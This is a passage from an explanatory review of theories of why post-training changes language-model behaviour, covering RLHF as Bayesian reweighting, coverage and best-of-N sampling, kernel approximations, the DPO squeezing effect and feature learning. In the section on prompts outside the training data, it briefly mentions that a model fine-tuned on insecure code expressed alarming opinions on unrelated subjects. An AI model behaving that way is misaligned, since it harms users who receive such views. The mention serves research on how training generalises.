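With $\beta$ at 0.1, the formula raises that probability to the tenth power, as if the model had received the same evidence ten times. This is ordinary Bayesian updating only if one redefines the evidence to fit. A reward model's scores also aren't given as log-probabilities of anything in particular. The Bayesian reading is useful for organising the subject, but no experiment could show that it is wrong, because any reward can be treated as "evidence" in this way.

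Korbak and colleagues argue that this reading usefully separates choosing a target distribution from producing samples from it. Training is one way to produce the samples, and another is rejection sampling, which draws responses from the starting model and discards some of them. In the example with $\beta$ at 0.1, it would keep every correct response and about one in 22,000 of the others. The remaining responses follow $\pi^*$ exactly, although the model's weights haven't changed. If correct answers start at 1 in 1,000, this takes on average a little under a thousand draws for each response kept.

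Probably the best theoretical argument for the elicitation view is that any output of a model that fully optimised the RLHF objective could also come from its starting model plus a filter. But the filter may contain much of the ability. For example, a random typist with a perfect proof checker would eventually produce a proof of any provable theorem, but few people would say that the typist already knew the mathematics.

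The theory also doesn't cover instruction fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues note that supervised training reduces a KL divergence too, but from the distribution of the training examples. Its best solution is to match that distribution, so with unlimited examples and a flexible enough network, it would give the same result from any starting model. When 1,000 examples are enough to turn a base model into an assistant, the reason must therefore lie in how the network learns from so few, which the objective alone doesn't determine.

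### How close training comes to the best solution

Training may stop well short of $\pi^*$, and a network may be unable to represent it exactly. Korbak and colleagues also acknowledge that their account doesn't explain why, during RLHF, the average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

A short calculation gives a possible reason. Suppose the rewards of the starting model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ then shifts the whole curve up by $\sigma^2/\beta$, and the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one is $\sigma^2/2\beta^2$. Combining the two gives

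$$\text{gain in reward} = \sigma\sqrt{2\,\text{KL}}$$

This matches the observed pattern, but it is a comparison of the best solutions for different values of $\beta$, while the pattern was observed over a single run with one value. The explanation works only if a model passes close to the best solutions for stronger penalties before it reaches the final one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance. This is weak evidence that an unfinished run resembles a finished run with a stronger penalty. The usual RLHF algorithm also limits how far the model moves at each step, which could hide the effect of the explicit penalty.

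### Inferring a task from a prompt

An older theory applied the same idea to prompts. A base model can often do a task when its prompt includes a few examples, with no change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) suggests that the model uses the examples to identify the task rather than to learn it.

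In their theory, every pretraining document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that determines how its words follow one another. To predict a document well, a model must infer its concept. Given a prompt, a perfect model would average its predictions over all the concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output}\mid\text{concept},\text{prompt})\;p(\text{concept}\mid\text{prompt})\;d(\text{concept})$$

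Each example multiplies the odds of the right concept, much as a reward multiplies the odds of a good response. Suppose the right concept starts with odds of one to a million, and each example is ten times as likely under it as under the alternatives. After six examples the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1. This would explain how a page of text like URIAL's can change a base model's behaviour so much, even if few web pages show a helpful assistant.

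A prompt made of separate examples is unlike a real biography, which doesn't jump from one person to another after a few words. Xie and colleagues prove that a perfect model still converges on the best answer as the number of examples grows, if each example reveals more about the concept than the jumps between examples obscure. Longer examples make this easier.

To test the theory, they trained models on 1,000 documents in a small artificial language with five concepts. The models did better when prompts contained more examples or longer ones, as the theory predicts. In-context learning failed when the pretraining data had only one concept or when its words followed one another at random. It also failed when the prompts came from five concepts absent from pretraining. That last result fits the view that a prompt only selects among concepts the model learned in pretraining. But training on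 only five concepts does little to teach a model a general method for learning new ones, so larger models might do better.

Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, which fits the theory less well because their order contains almost no information about the concept. The models were evidently rough approximations of the perfect model in the proof. *What and How does In-Context Learning Learn?* (2023) later extended the theory to a broader class of hidden concepts, again treating the model as averaging over possibilities.

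### The coverage principle

If post-training mostly reweights responses, a good base model is one that gives good responses enough probability to work with. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this idea into a measurement. Let $\pi(y\mid x)$ be some reference distribution of responses $y$ to prompts $x$, and $\hat\pi(y\mid x)$ the pretrained model's. The coverage profile is

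$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi) = P\Big[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)} \ge N\Big]$$

with $x$ drawn from the prompts and $y$ from the reference. It is the share of reference responses that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the reference does. Despite the name, a lower value is better. If every prompt has exactly one correct response, and the reference always gives it, the profile is the share of prompts for which the model gives the correct response a probability of $1/N$ or less.

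$N$ corresponds to the number of attempts in best-of-$N$ sampling. Five hundred attempts will almost certainly include a correct response with a probability of 1%, but almost never one with a probability of one in a million. Chen and colleagues prove more generally that if the number of attempts is proportional to $N$, best-of-$N$ falls short of the reference's average reward by roughly $\text{Cov}_N$. They therefore describe good coverage as necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ sampling to work.

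They don't prove the same for reinforcement learning, and they say the minimal conditions for that aren't clear. Their measure can also be too strict because it compares whole responses, and a model may reach the right answer by reasoning that the reference never uses. They note that covering the answers is enough for tasks where only the final answer matters.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

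Developers usually judge pretraining by its loss, also called cross-entropy. Except for a constant that depends only on the data, this is the KL divergence from the data to the model, or the average of $\log\frac{\pi}{\hat\pi}$. Coverage depends on how often that logarithm is very large. Chen and colleagues show that

$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{\text{KL}}{\log N - 1}$$

so a low enough KL divergence does guarantee good coverage. But the divergence for a whole response adds up over its tokens. At only 0.01 per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has a divergence of 10, and the formula would then require about $10^{44}$ attempts to guarantee a failure rate below 10%.

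The guarantee is often far too pessimistic, because a few extreme cases can dominate an average. Suppose one kind of response makes up 1 in 10,000 responses in the data and is missing from the training sample. A model that matches the sample gives it a probability of zero, which makes the KL divergence infinite even though the model covers all but 1 in 10,000 responses.

Loss and coverage can move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues showed this with small transformers that had to find a path through a network of numbered points. Each network had eight layers of four points between the start and the finish. In six of the layers only one point led onwards, but in the other two an odd and an even point both did, so there were four valid paths. For 90% of the networks, the training data used a path chosen by one rule about odd and even numbers, and for the other 10%, a path chosen by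 the opposite rule. The prompt encoded which rule applied, but in a form too hard for the model to learn.

The researchers first trained a model on equal shares of both kinds of network and a third kind with randomly chosen paths, then fine-tuned it on the 90/10 mixture. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily, but coverage improved at first and then got worse as the model moved probability from the rarer kind of path to the common one. When the model had many attempts, its success rate followed coverage much more closely than it followed the KL divergence, and the best checkpoint came partway through fine-tuning. With few attempts, the two measures predicted success about equally well.

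A simplified calculation shows why. A model that can't distinguish the two kinds of problem minimises its average loss by giving the common path 90% probability and the rare one 10%. Its loss is then 0.33, compared with 0.69 for an even split. But with eight attempts per problem, the even split finds the right path at least once 99.6% of the time, while the 90/10 split does so about 96% of the time.

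Xie and colleagues had also found that loss can be a poor predictor of accuracy. In one test, a 12-layer transformer reached 81% accuracy with a loss of 1.33 on held-out text, while an LSTM, an older type of network, reached 96% with a slightly worse loss of 1.35. Pretraining loss was a much better predictor in the chess experiments, perhaps because no model there had to get worse at one kind of position to get better at another.

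Next-token training tends to produce good coverage, according to the main theorem in *The Coverage Principle*. If a model makes a training example $N$ times less likely than the true distribution does, its loss on that example is $\log N$ higher. A model that did this often would fit the data much worse than the true distribution, so training would not produce it. The resulting guarantee need not get worse with longer responses. In a second experiment, with paths of three different lengths, the KL divergence grew in proportion to the length while coverage stayed about the same.

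The theorem applies to the model that best fits the data, which ordinary training may not find. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model, basic gradient descent can produce worse coverage on longer responses, and that limiting the size of each step removes the problem.

### When the pretraining data don't cover the task

The theorem is about how well a model covers its pretraining data. To apply it to a new task, Chen and colleagues assume that the data distribution already includes successful responses to that task with reasonable probability. If the data contain a correct response 10% of the time, a model that covers the data well will cover correct responses nearly as well, but it will need about ten times as many attempts, and its failure rate may be up to ten times as high.

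This assumption looks safe for instruction following, because web text contains so many questions with answers. But in the dispute about whether post-training creates new abilities, it presupposes an answer. No pretraining text defines the string functions that Yuan and colleagues invented, and hardly any could contain the correct output of applying three of them in a row. If a model gives that output more than a negligible probability, it must have generalised from other things it learned, and the theorem doesn't describe how. The theorem also assumes that the network can represent the data distribution exactly, and that prompts come from the same distribution in pretraining and post-training. Chen and colleagues expect that they could relax the last assumption by adding a term for the mismatch.

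Coverage is therefore more useful for diagnosis than for explanation. It identifies what a base model needs for best-of-$N$ sampling to succeed on a task, but explaining why a particular model has good coverage of a task that nobody wrote about is much the same problem as explaining why it can do the task at all.

### The cost of finding rare answers

The exact solution assumes that training knows the reward of every response. A real run learns a reward only by producing a response and checking it. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study what this search costs. They measure a starting model by its coverage coefficient,

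$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,y}\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

which is roughly how many responses one must draw from the starting model before seeing a high reward by chance. If one correct answer goes from 1 in 1,000 to 0.96, the coefficient is about 960.

The coefficient is at most $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, which is about 22,000 when $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. This limit holds even for the one-in-a-billion answer, which would take around a billion draws to find by chance, because the penalty is so strong that the best solution itself hardly ever gives that answer. A method can therefore come close to the best solution without ever finding the rare answer.

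Foster and colleagues distinguish between the number of responses a method has to draw from the model and the number whose reward it has to check. The number of checks matters when people do the checking. Foster and colleagues show that clever exploration can keep it low even when the starting model has poor coverage. But in the worst case, the number of draws can't be much smaller than $C_{\text{cov}}$ unless the method checks a large share of all possible responses or the coefficient is near its limit.

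When a single hidden response earns a high reward and the starting model rarely produces it, a method can keep sampling from the starting model until the response appears. It can also try different settings of the model's adjustable weights until one makes the response common, but the number of settings to try grows exponentially with the number of weights.

The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many pairs of responses from the starting model and checks their rewards only when a pair differs in some way that earlier pairs did not. It uses these rewards to estimate the rewards of all other responses, then applies rejection sampling. This takes more computation but less feedback. Common methods such as an online version of direct preference optimisation have no such mechanism, and in the worst case the number of rewards they must check is about equal to the coverage coefficient.

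These results apply to models in which the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, including networks in which only the last layer changes. The experiments showed that retraining the output layer alone recovered only part of a chat model's gain in mathematics, so the worst cases could be different when the whole network changes.

Foster and colleagues also prove that, under further assumptions, exploring one step at a time can make the search much more efficient. In an idealised example, a solution has ten steps, and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time. An attempt at the whole solution then succeeds once in ten billion tries. If one could check each step and retry it until it was right, finding the solution would take about a hundred attempts at single steps.

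### A direct test of coverage

Clay and colleagues tested the importance of coverage by changing a model's starting probabilities on purpose. The task was to produce one particular film quotation, about a box of chocolates, and the reward depended on whether the response contained it word for word. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned a copy of each model on a mixture of quotations, a fifth of which were the target. These are the percentages of responses that contained the target:

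| Model | Original, before RL | Original, after RL | Practised copy, before RL | Practised copy, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 42.8 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52 | 99.9 | 28.8 | 99.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48 | 10.0 | 14.0 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31 | 0.71 | 8.0 | 92.5 |

Every copy trained to produce the quotation learned the task, but the original models learned it only if they already produced the quotation fairly often. Copies trained to avoid the quotation never produced it, before or after reinforcement learning. The largest model did just as badly, although its pretraining data probably contained this famous line many times. A model may therefore fail to produce a text in response to a given prompt even if the text was in its pretraining data.

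The results also show that training can end far from the exact solution. If all the runs used the same $\beta$ and differed in nothing else, each should have multiplied the odds of success by the same factor. In the three original models with some initial success, the factors were about 27,000, 23 and 2.3. According to the formula, the last two models would have improved much more than they did. They presumably produced the quotation too rarely for the rewards to have much effect in the time available.

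A reward based on how few edits separated the output from the quotation raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%. Such a reward changes the target distribution as well as the search, because near misses also gain probability. The practised copy of the same model did worse with this reward than with the original one, probably because a near miss scored almost as high as an exact match.

### Prompts outside the training data

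The reweighting theory's greatest weakness is that it treats each prompt separately. The objective is an average over the training prompts, so the best solution for one prompt depends only on the starting model's responses to that prompt and their rewards. The model's responses to prompts that never appear in training don't affect the objective. The formula therefore can't predict that InstructGPT would follow instructions in French after training almost entirely in English, or that a model trained on insecure code would express alarming opinions about unrelated subjects.

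A theory of hidden concepts, like the one Xie and colleagues proposed for prompts, better explains how training on some prompts changes responses to others. A base model might continue a request as a helpful assistant would 10% of the time, in both English and French, and as an ordinary web page the rest of the time. Reweighting its responses to English prompts could raise the share of helpful responses to 99% in English and leave it at 10% in French. But if training raised the probability of a hidden "assistant" concept that governs both languages, the share would rise in both. InstructGPT's behaviour looks more like the second case, although it often answered French instructions in English. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in the same way, with characters as the hidden concepts.

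The theorem about in-context learning describes how a model with fixed weights responds to a prompt. It doesn't imply that training, which changes the weights, will adjust the probability of a shared concept. A network could instead learn separate adjustments for English and French, and it would earn the same reward on the English training prompts either way. The outcome depends on how much a weight change that improves the response to one prompt also changes the response to another.

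## Theories of how training changes a network's weights

Training a model on one prompt can change its response to another because the same weights produce both responses. A formula based on simplifying assumptions predicts this side effect fairly well for small classification tasks. But the formula uses measurements from a finished base model, so it can't explain how pretraining gave the model its abilities. The few theories that cover both pretraining and fine-tuning describe networks and data far simpler than a language model and its text.

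### Bounds based on counting possible models

Classical learning theory asks how much worse a model can do on new examples than on its training examples. Suppose training picks one of $M$ possible models after seeing $n$ examples. Any single model is unlikely to do much better on those examples than it does in general, but with enough models to choose from, some will do well by luck. A textbook calculation shows that, with 99% probability, the error rate on new examples exceeds the error rate on the training examples by at most

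$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln 100}{2n}}$$

A network with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has $2^{112\text{ billion}}$ possible settings. With 1,000 training examples, as in LIMA, the formula gives a bound of about 6,200, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 0.1 would take nearly 4 trillion examples. Classical theory also has subtler measures than the number of settings, but Simon and colleagues write that neural networks generalise better than the theory can guarantee or explain.

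The bound is so loose because it covers every setting of the weights, including those that fine-tuning would never reach. In 2020, Aghajanyan and colleagues tried to repair the argument with a measure called intrinsic dimension. They keep the pretrained weights $w_0$ and a random matrix $P$ fixed, write the fine-tuned weights as $w = w_0 + Pz$, and train only the short vector $z$. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest number of entries in $z$ for which this method works nearly as well as ordinary fine-tuning.

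Suppose 200 entries of 16 bits are enough for some task. The possible values of $w_0$ and $P$ don't need to be counted, because both were fixed before fine-tuning. With 10,000 examples, the bound is then 0.33, which is weak but no longer meaningless. With 1,000 examples, it is still slightly above 1.

Program length gives the same kind of guarantee. If someone had picked Olmo3-32B's 4,358-bit program for GSM8K by its score on the 7,500 training problems, it would almost certainly score at most 45 percentage points lower on new problems.

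Better bounds of this kind would still leave the main questions open. They start from the observation that a small change to the pretrained weights is enough, but don't explain why pretraining produced weights that need so little change. They also apply only to new examples from the same source as the training examples, so even a perfect guarantee for English instructions would not extend to French ones.

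### The kernel approximation

To predict how training on one prompt affects another, we need to follow the change in the weights. Let $f(x;w)$ be a number that the network computes for prompt $x$ with weights $w$. For example, it could be the log-odds that the model answers a request rather than continuing with another request. If fine-tuning moves the weights only a little from their pretrained values $w_0$, calculus gives

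$$f(x;w) \approx f(x;w_0) + \nabla f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

The gradient $\nabla f(x;w_0)$ lists how much $f$ would change per unit of change in each weight. Now take one training step of size $\eta$ on a prompt $x_1$, to reduce a loss $\ell$. The weights change by $-\eta\,\ell'\,\nabla f(x_1;w_0)$, where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to $f(x_1;w_0)$. Putting this into the approximation for a second prompt $x_2$ gives

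$$f(x_2;w)-f(x_2;w_0) \approx -\eta\,\ell'\,K(x_2,x_1),\qquad K(x_2,x_1)=\nabla f(x_2;w_0)\cdot\nabla f(x_1;w_0)$$

The function $K$, the neural tangent kernel, measures how much the gradients for two prompts overlap. If the overlap is positive, a change to the weights that raises $f$ for one prompt also raises it for the other. One theory of subliminal learning uses the same approximation.

Here is an example with two weights. The gradient of the log-odds of answering is $(2,1)$ for an English request and $(2,-1)$ for a French one, so the first weight affects both languages in the same way and the second affects them in opposite ways. At first the model answers each request 10% of the time, a log-odds of −2.2. The loss is the negative log-probability of answering the English request, and its derivative with respect to the log-odds is −0.9. A step of size 0.1 therefore changes the weights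 by $(0.18, 0.09)$. The English log-odds rise by 0.45 and the French by 0.27, so the model now answers the English request 14.8% of the time and the French one 12.7%.

If the gradients stay the same throughout training, the French log-odds always move three fifths as far as the English, because the overlap between the two gradients is 3 and the overlap of the English gradient with itself is 5. The table shows how often the model would answer the French request once training had raised the English figure from 10% to 99%, for this ratio and some others:

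| French change as a share of the English change | Chance of answering in French after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99% |
| 0.6 | 87% |
| 0.3 | 46% |
| 0 | 10% |
| −0.3 | 1.4% |

The kernel approximation allows training to affect responses to prompts that never appear in it, unlike the reweighting theory, which treats each prompt separately. A moderate overlap could explain why InstructGPT followed some French instructions but not reliably. But an overlap assumed after the fact can fit any result, so this explanation is worth little until someone measures the overlaps before fine-tuning and uses them to predict the result.

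### When fine-tuning fits the approximation

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tests the approximation on RoBERTa-base, a model that fills in missing words. It defines kernel behaviour as training in which each change in the output is close to what the gradient predicts and the gradients stay roughly constant.

They used 14 classification tasks, with 16 or 64 examples of each label. Most experiments turned the task into filling a gap. To classify a film review, for example, the model had to complete a sentence such as "It was" with "great" or "terrible". They compared ordinary fine-tuning with a classifier that used only the overlaps between gradients, measured before any fine-tuning. These are some of the accuracies with 64 examples of each label:

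| Task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Kernel classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 89.7 | 89.2 |
| Whether a sentence is subjective (Subj) | 92.9 | 91.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) | 68.9 | 66.5 |
| The same, with three possible answers (SNLI) | 77.3 | 65.5 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 93.2 | 77.8 |

The kernel classifier consistently performed almost as well as ordinary fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks. This shows that the pretrained gradients contain enough information to do those tasks, but fine-tuning might still do them in a different way. So Malladi and colleagues checked the two conditions directly and found that fine-tuning met them on eight tasks.

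They used a lenient standard, counting the approximation as good enough if it recovered at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. They acknowledge that they chose this threshold by hand, and they urge readers to look at the underlying numbers.

The prompt mattered a lot. When the researchers replaced the fill-in-the-blank prompt with a new classification layer, the kernel classifier fell as much as 16 points behind ordinary fine-tuning on tasks where it had trailed by only 3. The prompt for TREC was just a colon, which gave the model little indication that it should name a type of question. For SNLI, the neutral label put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, and the result was often ungrammatical.

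These results agree with their theorem, which says that fine-tuning shows kernel behaviour in very wide networks if the task is "natural". A task is natural if an infinitely wide pretrained model would already do it perfectly with the right prompt. Such a model has little left to learn, so fine-tuning barely needs to change its weights. But assuming that a task is natural comes close to assuming that the pretrained model already had the ability, so the theorem can't be used to show that it did.

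Some results don't fit this account. RoBERTa did much better than chance on SNLI before fine-tuning, but the kernel classifier did badly. On RTE, the model started close to chance, but the kernel classifier nearly matched fine-tuning. So a model can show kernel behaviour on a task it couldn't do before fine-tuning, because its gradients can contain information that its answers don't yet reflect.

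The kernel approximation can also fail because of the training method. The kernel classifier did well at sorting news stories by topic, but fine-tuning on the same task with Adam, the method most developers use, did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that small steps would have been enough for the task, while the most accurate run used larger ones. Adam also rescales the change to each weight. Early in training, this rescaling is close to using only the sign of each entry in the gradient, and they derived a kernel for that case. They cite another group's finding that no kernel can describe Adam in general, including late in training with large batches.

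Where kernel behaviour holds, it helps explain why fine-tuning works in a small random subspace, as in the experiments on intrinsic dimension. A random projection into enough dimensions roughly preserves the overlaps between a set of vectors, and the number of dimensions needed depends on how many vectors there are, not on how many entries each vector has. Malladi and colleagues apply this to LoRA, where one of the two thin matrices starts random. If its rank is high enough, the kernel and the course of training stay almost the same.

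All of this evidence comes from one small model and tasks with a few possible answers. An assistant picks each token from tens of thousands, and developers train it on far more than 64 examples of each kind.

### The influence of a single example

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a thesis that includes joint work with Danica Sutherland, applies the same reasoning one step at a time to models that generate text. Suppose a training step makes token $y$ more likely after text $x_u$. The log-probabilities of all tokens after some other text $x_o$ then change by about

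$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx\eta\,A(x_o)\,K(x_o,x_u)\,\big(e_y-\pi(\cdot\mid x_u)\big)$$

Here $e_y$ is a vector with 1 for the token $y$ and 0 for every other token. The last factor is the gap between the training example and the model's prediction, and it shrinks as the model learns the example. $K$ is now a matrix of gradient overlaps, and $A$ keeps the new probabilities adding up to 1. Ren compares the gap to a force that the other two factors reshape before it acts on the model's response to $x_o$.

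This analysis explains why direct preference optimisation often makes even the preferred response less probable, along with the rejected one. Ren calls the cause the squeezing effect.

Suppose, for example, that a model gives four tokens probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1%, and training lowers the probability of the last one. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises each of the others in proportion to its current probability. After one step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, the probabilities are 68.3%, 25.3%, 6.2% and 0.2%. Training penalised only the fourth token, but the second and third also lost probability, and the most likely token gained everything the other three lost.

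Preference training pushes the preferred response up at the same time. If both responses were single tokens after the same text, and the two pushes were equally strong, these side effects would cancel exactly. But real responses soon diverge, so most of the pushes apply after different text and may not cancel. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), squeezing occurs when the model already assigns the rejected response a low probability, as with the 1% token here. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply and proposes a training method that avoids them.

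This is an advantage over the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which describes only where training would end if it ran to completion, whereas squeezing happens during training. The step-by-step formula is less useful over long runs, because $K$ can change after every step and researchers would have to keep measuring it.

### Reinforcement learning and rising confidence

In January 2026, Tomihari extended this analysis to reinforcement learning by splitting the kernel into two parts. One part comes from changes to the output matrix and equals the overlap $\phi(x_o)\cdot\phi(x_u)$ between the model's internal representations of the two texts. The other comes from changes to the rest of the network.

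If the overlap between representations is positive, rewarding the model for producing a token in one context has an effect, through the first part, in every context. It raises that token's score more than any other token's, whether or not the token makes sense there. Tomihari found that the cosine similarity between representations of different samples averaged 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B, with a minimum of 0.25, and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B, with a minimum of 0.04, so the overlaps in these samples were all positive.

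In reinforcement learning, a model trains on answers it samples itself, so rewards mostly go to tokens it already gives high probability. Tomihari argues that this helps to explain why such training makes models more confident and their output less varied.

This argument is incomplete. If every answer got the same positive reward, the model would not change on average. Training would reinforce common tokens more often but by less each time, because the gap $e_y-\pi$ is smaller for a token that is already likely. These two effects cancel exactly, which is also why random rewards should have no average effect. Confidence must therefore rise for another reason. Correct answers may tend to be the ones the model already prefers, or chance differences between small samples may build up over many steps.

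Because the first part of the kernel distinguishes poorly between contexts, Tomihari expects useful learning to depend on the second part, which also involves the output matrix. In one training run, the output matrix approached its final values faster than the other weights did. Training the output matrix alone before training the whole network made reinforcement learning faster. This supports the analysis, but it doesn't show that the output matrix contains most of what the model learned.

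### When the representation itself changes

The kernel approximation assumes that gradients stay fixed, so the network keeps combining the same features of its input. In feature learning, the network's internal representation changes, and it begins responding to different features. Simon and colleagues call these the "lazy" and "rich" regimes. In very wide networks, which regime occurs depends on how one scales the final layer's initial weights.

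An experiment in which a network of 200 neurons learns to imitate a network of three illustrates the difference. When the larger network's output is multiplied by 30, the loss falls although its weights hardly move, because the multiplier magnifies tiny changes. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the weights have to grow a lot, and they cluster around the directions used by the three neurons, so only in this case does the network learn how the data were made.

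Learning features can greatly reduce the number of examples a network needs. Telgarsky's *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory* gives a standard example. The input is a long list of positive and negative numbers of equal size, and the answer depends only on whether the first two have the same sign. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs that could matter. A kernel computed from random starting weights treats all the pairs alike, so the number of examples it needs grows roughly in proportion to the number of pairs. A network that learns features can find the two relevant inputs and concentrate on them.

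The distinction between lazy training and feature learning is a poor match for the one between eliciting old abilities and creating new ones. The kernel classifier reached 66.5% on RTE with fixed features, starting from a model that did barely better than chance. A network can gain a new skill by combining features it already has. It might also change its features only to do a familiar task more reliably.

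It is also unclear which regime describes the training of an assistant. Simon and colleagues say recent evidence suggests that language models are nearly lazy during fine-tuning, citing work by Malladi's group and by Ren and Sutherland. The small changes in individual weights seem consistent with this. But a small change to every weight can switch on a neuron that was barely active, which changes the gradients for all the weights that feed into it. Minder and colleagues also found some features only in a chat model, which is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning is nearly lazy. A short run of instruction fine-tuning may well be close to lazy while months of reinforcement learning are not.

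### A model of both stages that can be solved

A theory of fine-tuning should ideally start before pretraining and calculate what each stage does. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) does this for a very simple task. Each prompt is a list of input vectors $x_i$ and numbers $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, and the model has to work out the hidden vector $w$. The inputs are normally distributed, and the network is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear step.

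For long prompts, the pretrained network averages the products $x_i y_i$. In each direction, this average equals the hidden value multiplied by the variance of the inputs, so the network has to divide by that variance, which it learns from the pretraining data. If the inputs had a variance of 0.1 in some direction during pretraining but 1.1 in a later test, the network would divide by 0.1 instead of 1.1, and its answer in that direction would be 11 times too large.

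Supervised fine-tuning trains the network on worked solutions that approach $w$ in steps. Javanmard and colleagues prove that gradient descent on these examples finds the solution closest to the pretrained weights. This solution replaces the pretrained values only in directions that the fine-tuning data cover.

The analysis predicts that the best fine-tuning examples are "hard" ones, in directions that were rare in pretraining and where the model makes its largest errors. If the examples also include directions the model has already learned well, fine-tuning replaces good values with worse ones, especially when the dataset is large. Supervised fine-tuning should therefore work best with small, carefully chosen datasets, and reinforcement learning with large ones that aren't too difficult for the pretrained model. Experiments with GPT-2 supported these predictions, although GPT-2 was doing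 the same regression task rather than writing text.

Some results from real language models look similar. LIMA did well after fine-tuning on 1,000 selected examples, and when Bansal and colleagues trained on many supervised mathematics solutions, scores on other subjects fell. But "hard" has a narrow meaning in the theoretical model, which doesn't represent the difficulty of a mathematics problem that takes 20 steps, each of them common in the pretraining text.

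The treatment of reinforcement learning is less convincing. Javanmard and colleagues keep the mathematics manageable by replacing it with training that reduces the squared distance between the final answer and the true $w$. They acknowledge that this leaves out sampling. The substitution also removes the main obstacle in real reinforcement learning, because a squared distance provides a direction for improvement even when every answer is wrong.

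The two-matrix network that Springer and colleagues used to explain overtraining also covers both stages. Theorists can solve both models' equations because everything pretraining learns reduces to a short list of variances in one model and pattern strengths in the other. Neither model includes anything like a request, let alone one in two languages.

### What the theories take as given

Theorists can work out a network's kernel from its design when it starts from random weights, but for a pretrained model they have to measure the kernel on the model itself. If English and French requests have overlapping gradients in GPT-3, the kernel approximation explains why fine-tuning on one affects the other. But it doesn't explain why pretraining produced that overlap.

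The pretraining loss alone doesn't fill this gap. In the experiments with invented biographies, models that had all memorised their text almost perfectly differed widely in how many questions they could answer after fine-tuning. So a theory that predicts whether a model will follow instructions needs a description of the text as well as the loss. No accepted theory describes natural text in enough detail. Such a theory would have to explain why a network trained on documents in different languages and about different subjects uses the same weights for all of them.

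Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, one of which is to find out whether models learn mainly from a small set of statistics in the data, and what those statistics are. The other nine include how to define a feature, why some training algorithms work better than others, and whether differently trained models learn similar representations. None is devoted to fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning appears only in a list of methods to which better solvable models might apply.

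Telgarsky's first open problem is to find the exact conditions under which gradient descent learns features. He describes the kernel as the only general tool, and as a baseline for what networks can do without feature learning. Results that go beyond the kernel cover special cases. For instance, one proof about the two-sign example no longer works if the network starts from standard initial weights or if the answer depends on three inputs. He lists the question as open for practical networks, including the transformers used in language models. He mentions the difference between pretraining and post-training once, suggesting that a better description of the path gradient descent follows might explain it.

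### The case for optimism

Simon and colleagues expect theorists to solve these problems within about ten years. They point out that researchers know the equations of training and can record every weight at every step, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. Large models that work well are also recent, and many of the regularities that theorists now hope to explain became visible only at that scale. They answer the objection that decades of effort have produced no theory by saying that other major sciences took decades too.

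They also argue that partial theories are already useful. In an interview published by Imbue, a company that funds the work, Simon describes a method for choosing settings such as the learning rate. Developers used to find settings that worked on a small model but failed on a large one. Theorists worked out how the settings should change with the width of the network, so developers can now tune a small model and adjust the settings for a large one. Simon compares this to testing a scale model of a bridge, which is informative only if the engineer knows how stress changes with size.

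This is a good reply to people who think theory is useless, but it does little to help explain assistants. A learning rate is a single number that applies to any data, while following instructions depends on what the data mean. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their field to physics, the study of circuits inside models to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. They say their own work is furthest from the last of these, and they expect that building up to large language models will take considerable time.

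Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose the more direct approach of studying how behaviours develop during training instead of examining only finished models. They complain that developers try to "fix in post", fine-tuning unwanted behaviour away without asking how it arose. They suggest three increasingly difficult tests of understanding: predicting a property of a model before training ends, adjusting training partway through if an unwanted property is developing, and eventually designing training that reliably produces the desired property.

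So far, the first test has gone best for pretraining loss, which developers can forecast from a model's size and computing budget. There has been some success with other properties. Biderman and colleagues cite a finding that a model's partly trained checkpoints predict what it will finally memorise better than smaller, fully trained models do. They also cite evidence that a smooth overall loss can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which appear only when researchers separate the loss by type of example. They warn that a successful forecast isn't an explanation, since a curve fitted to past runs can be accurate even if nobody knows why.

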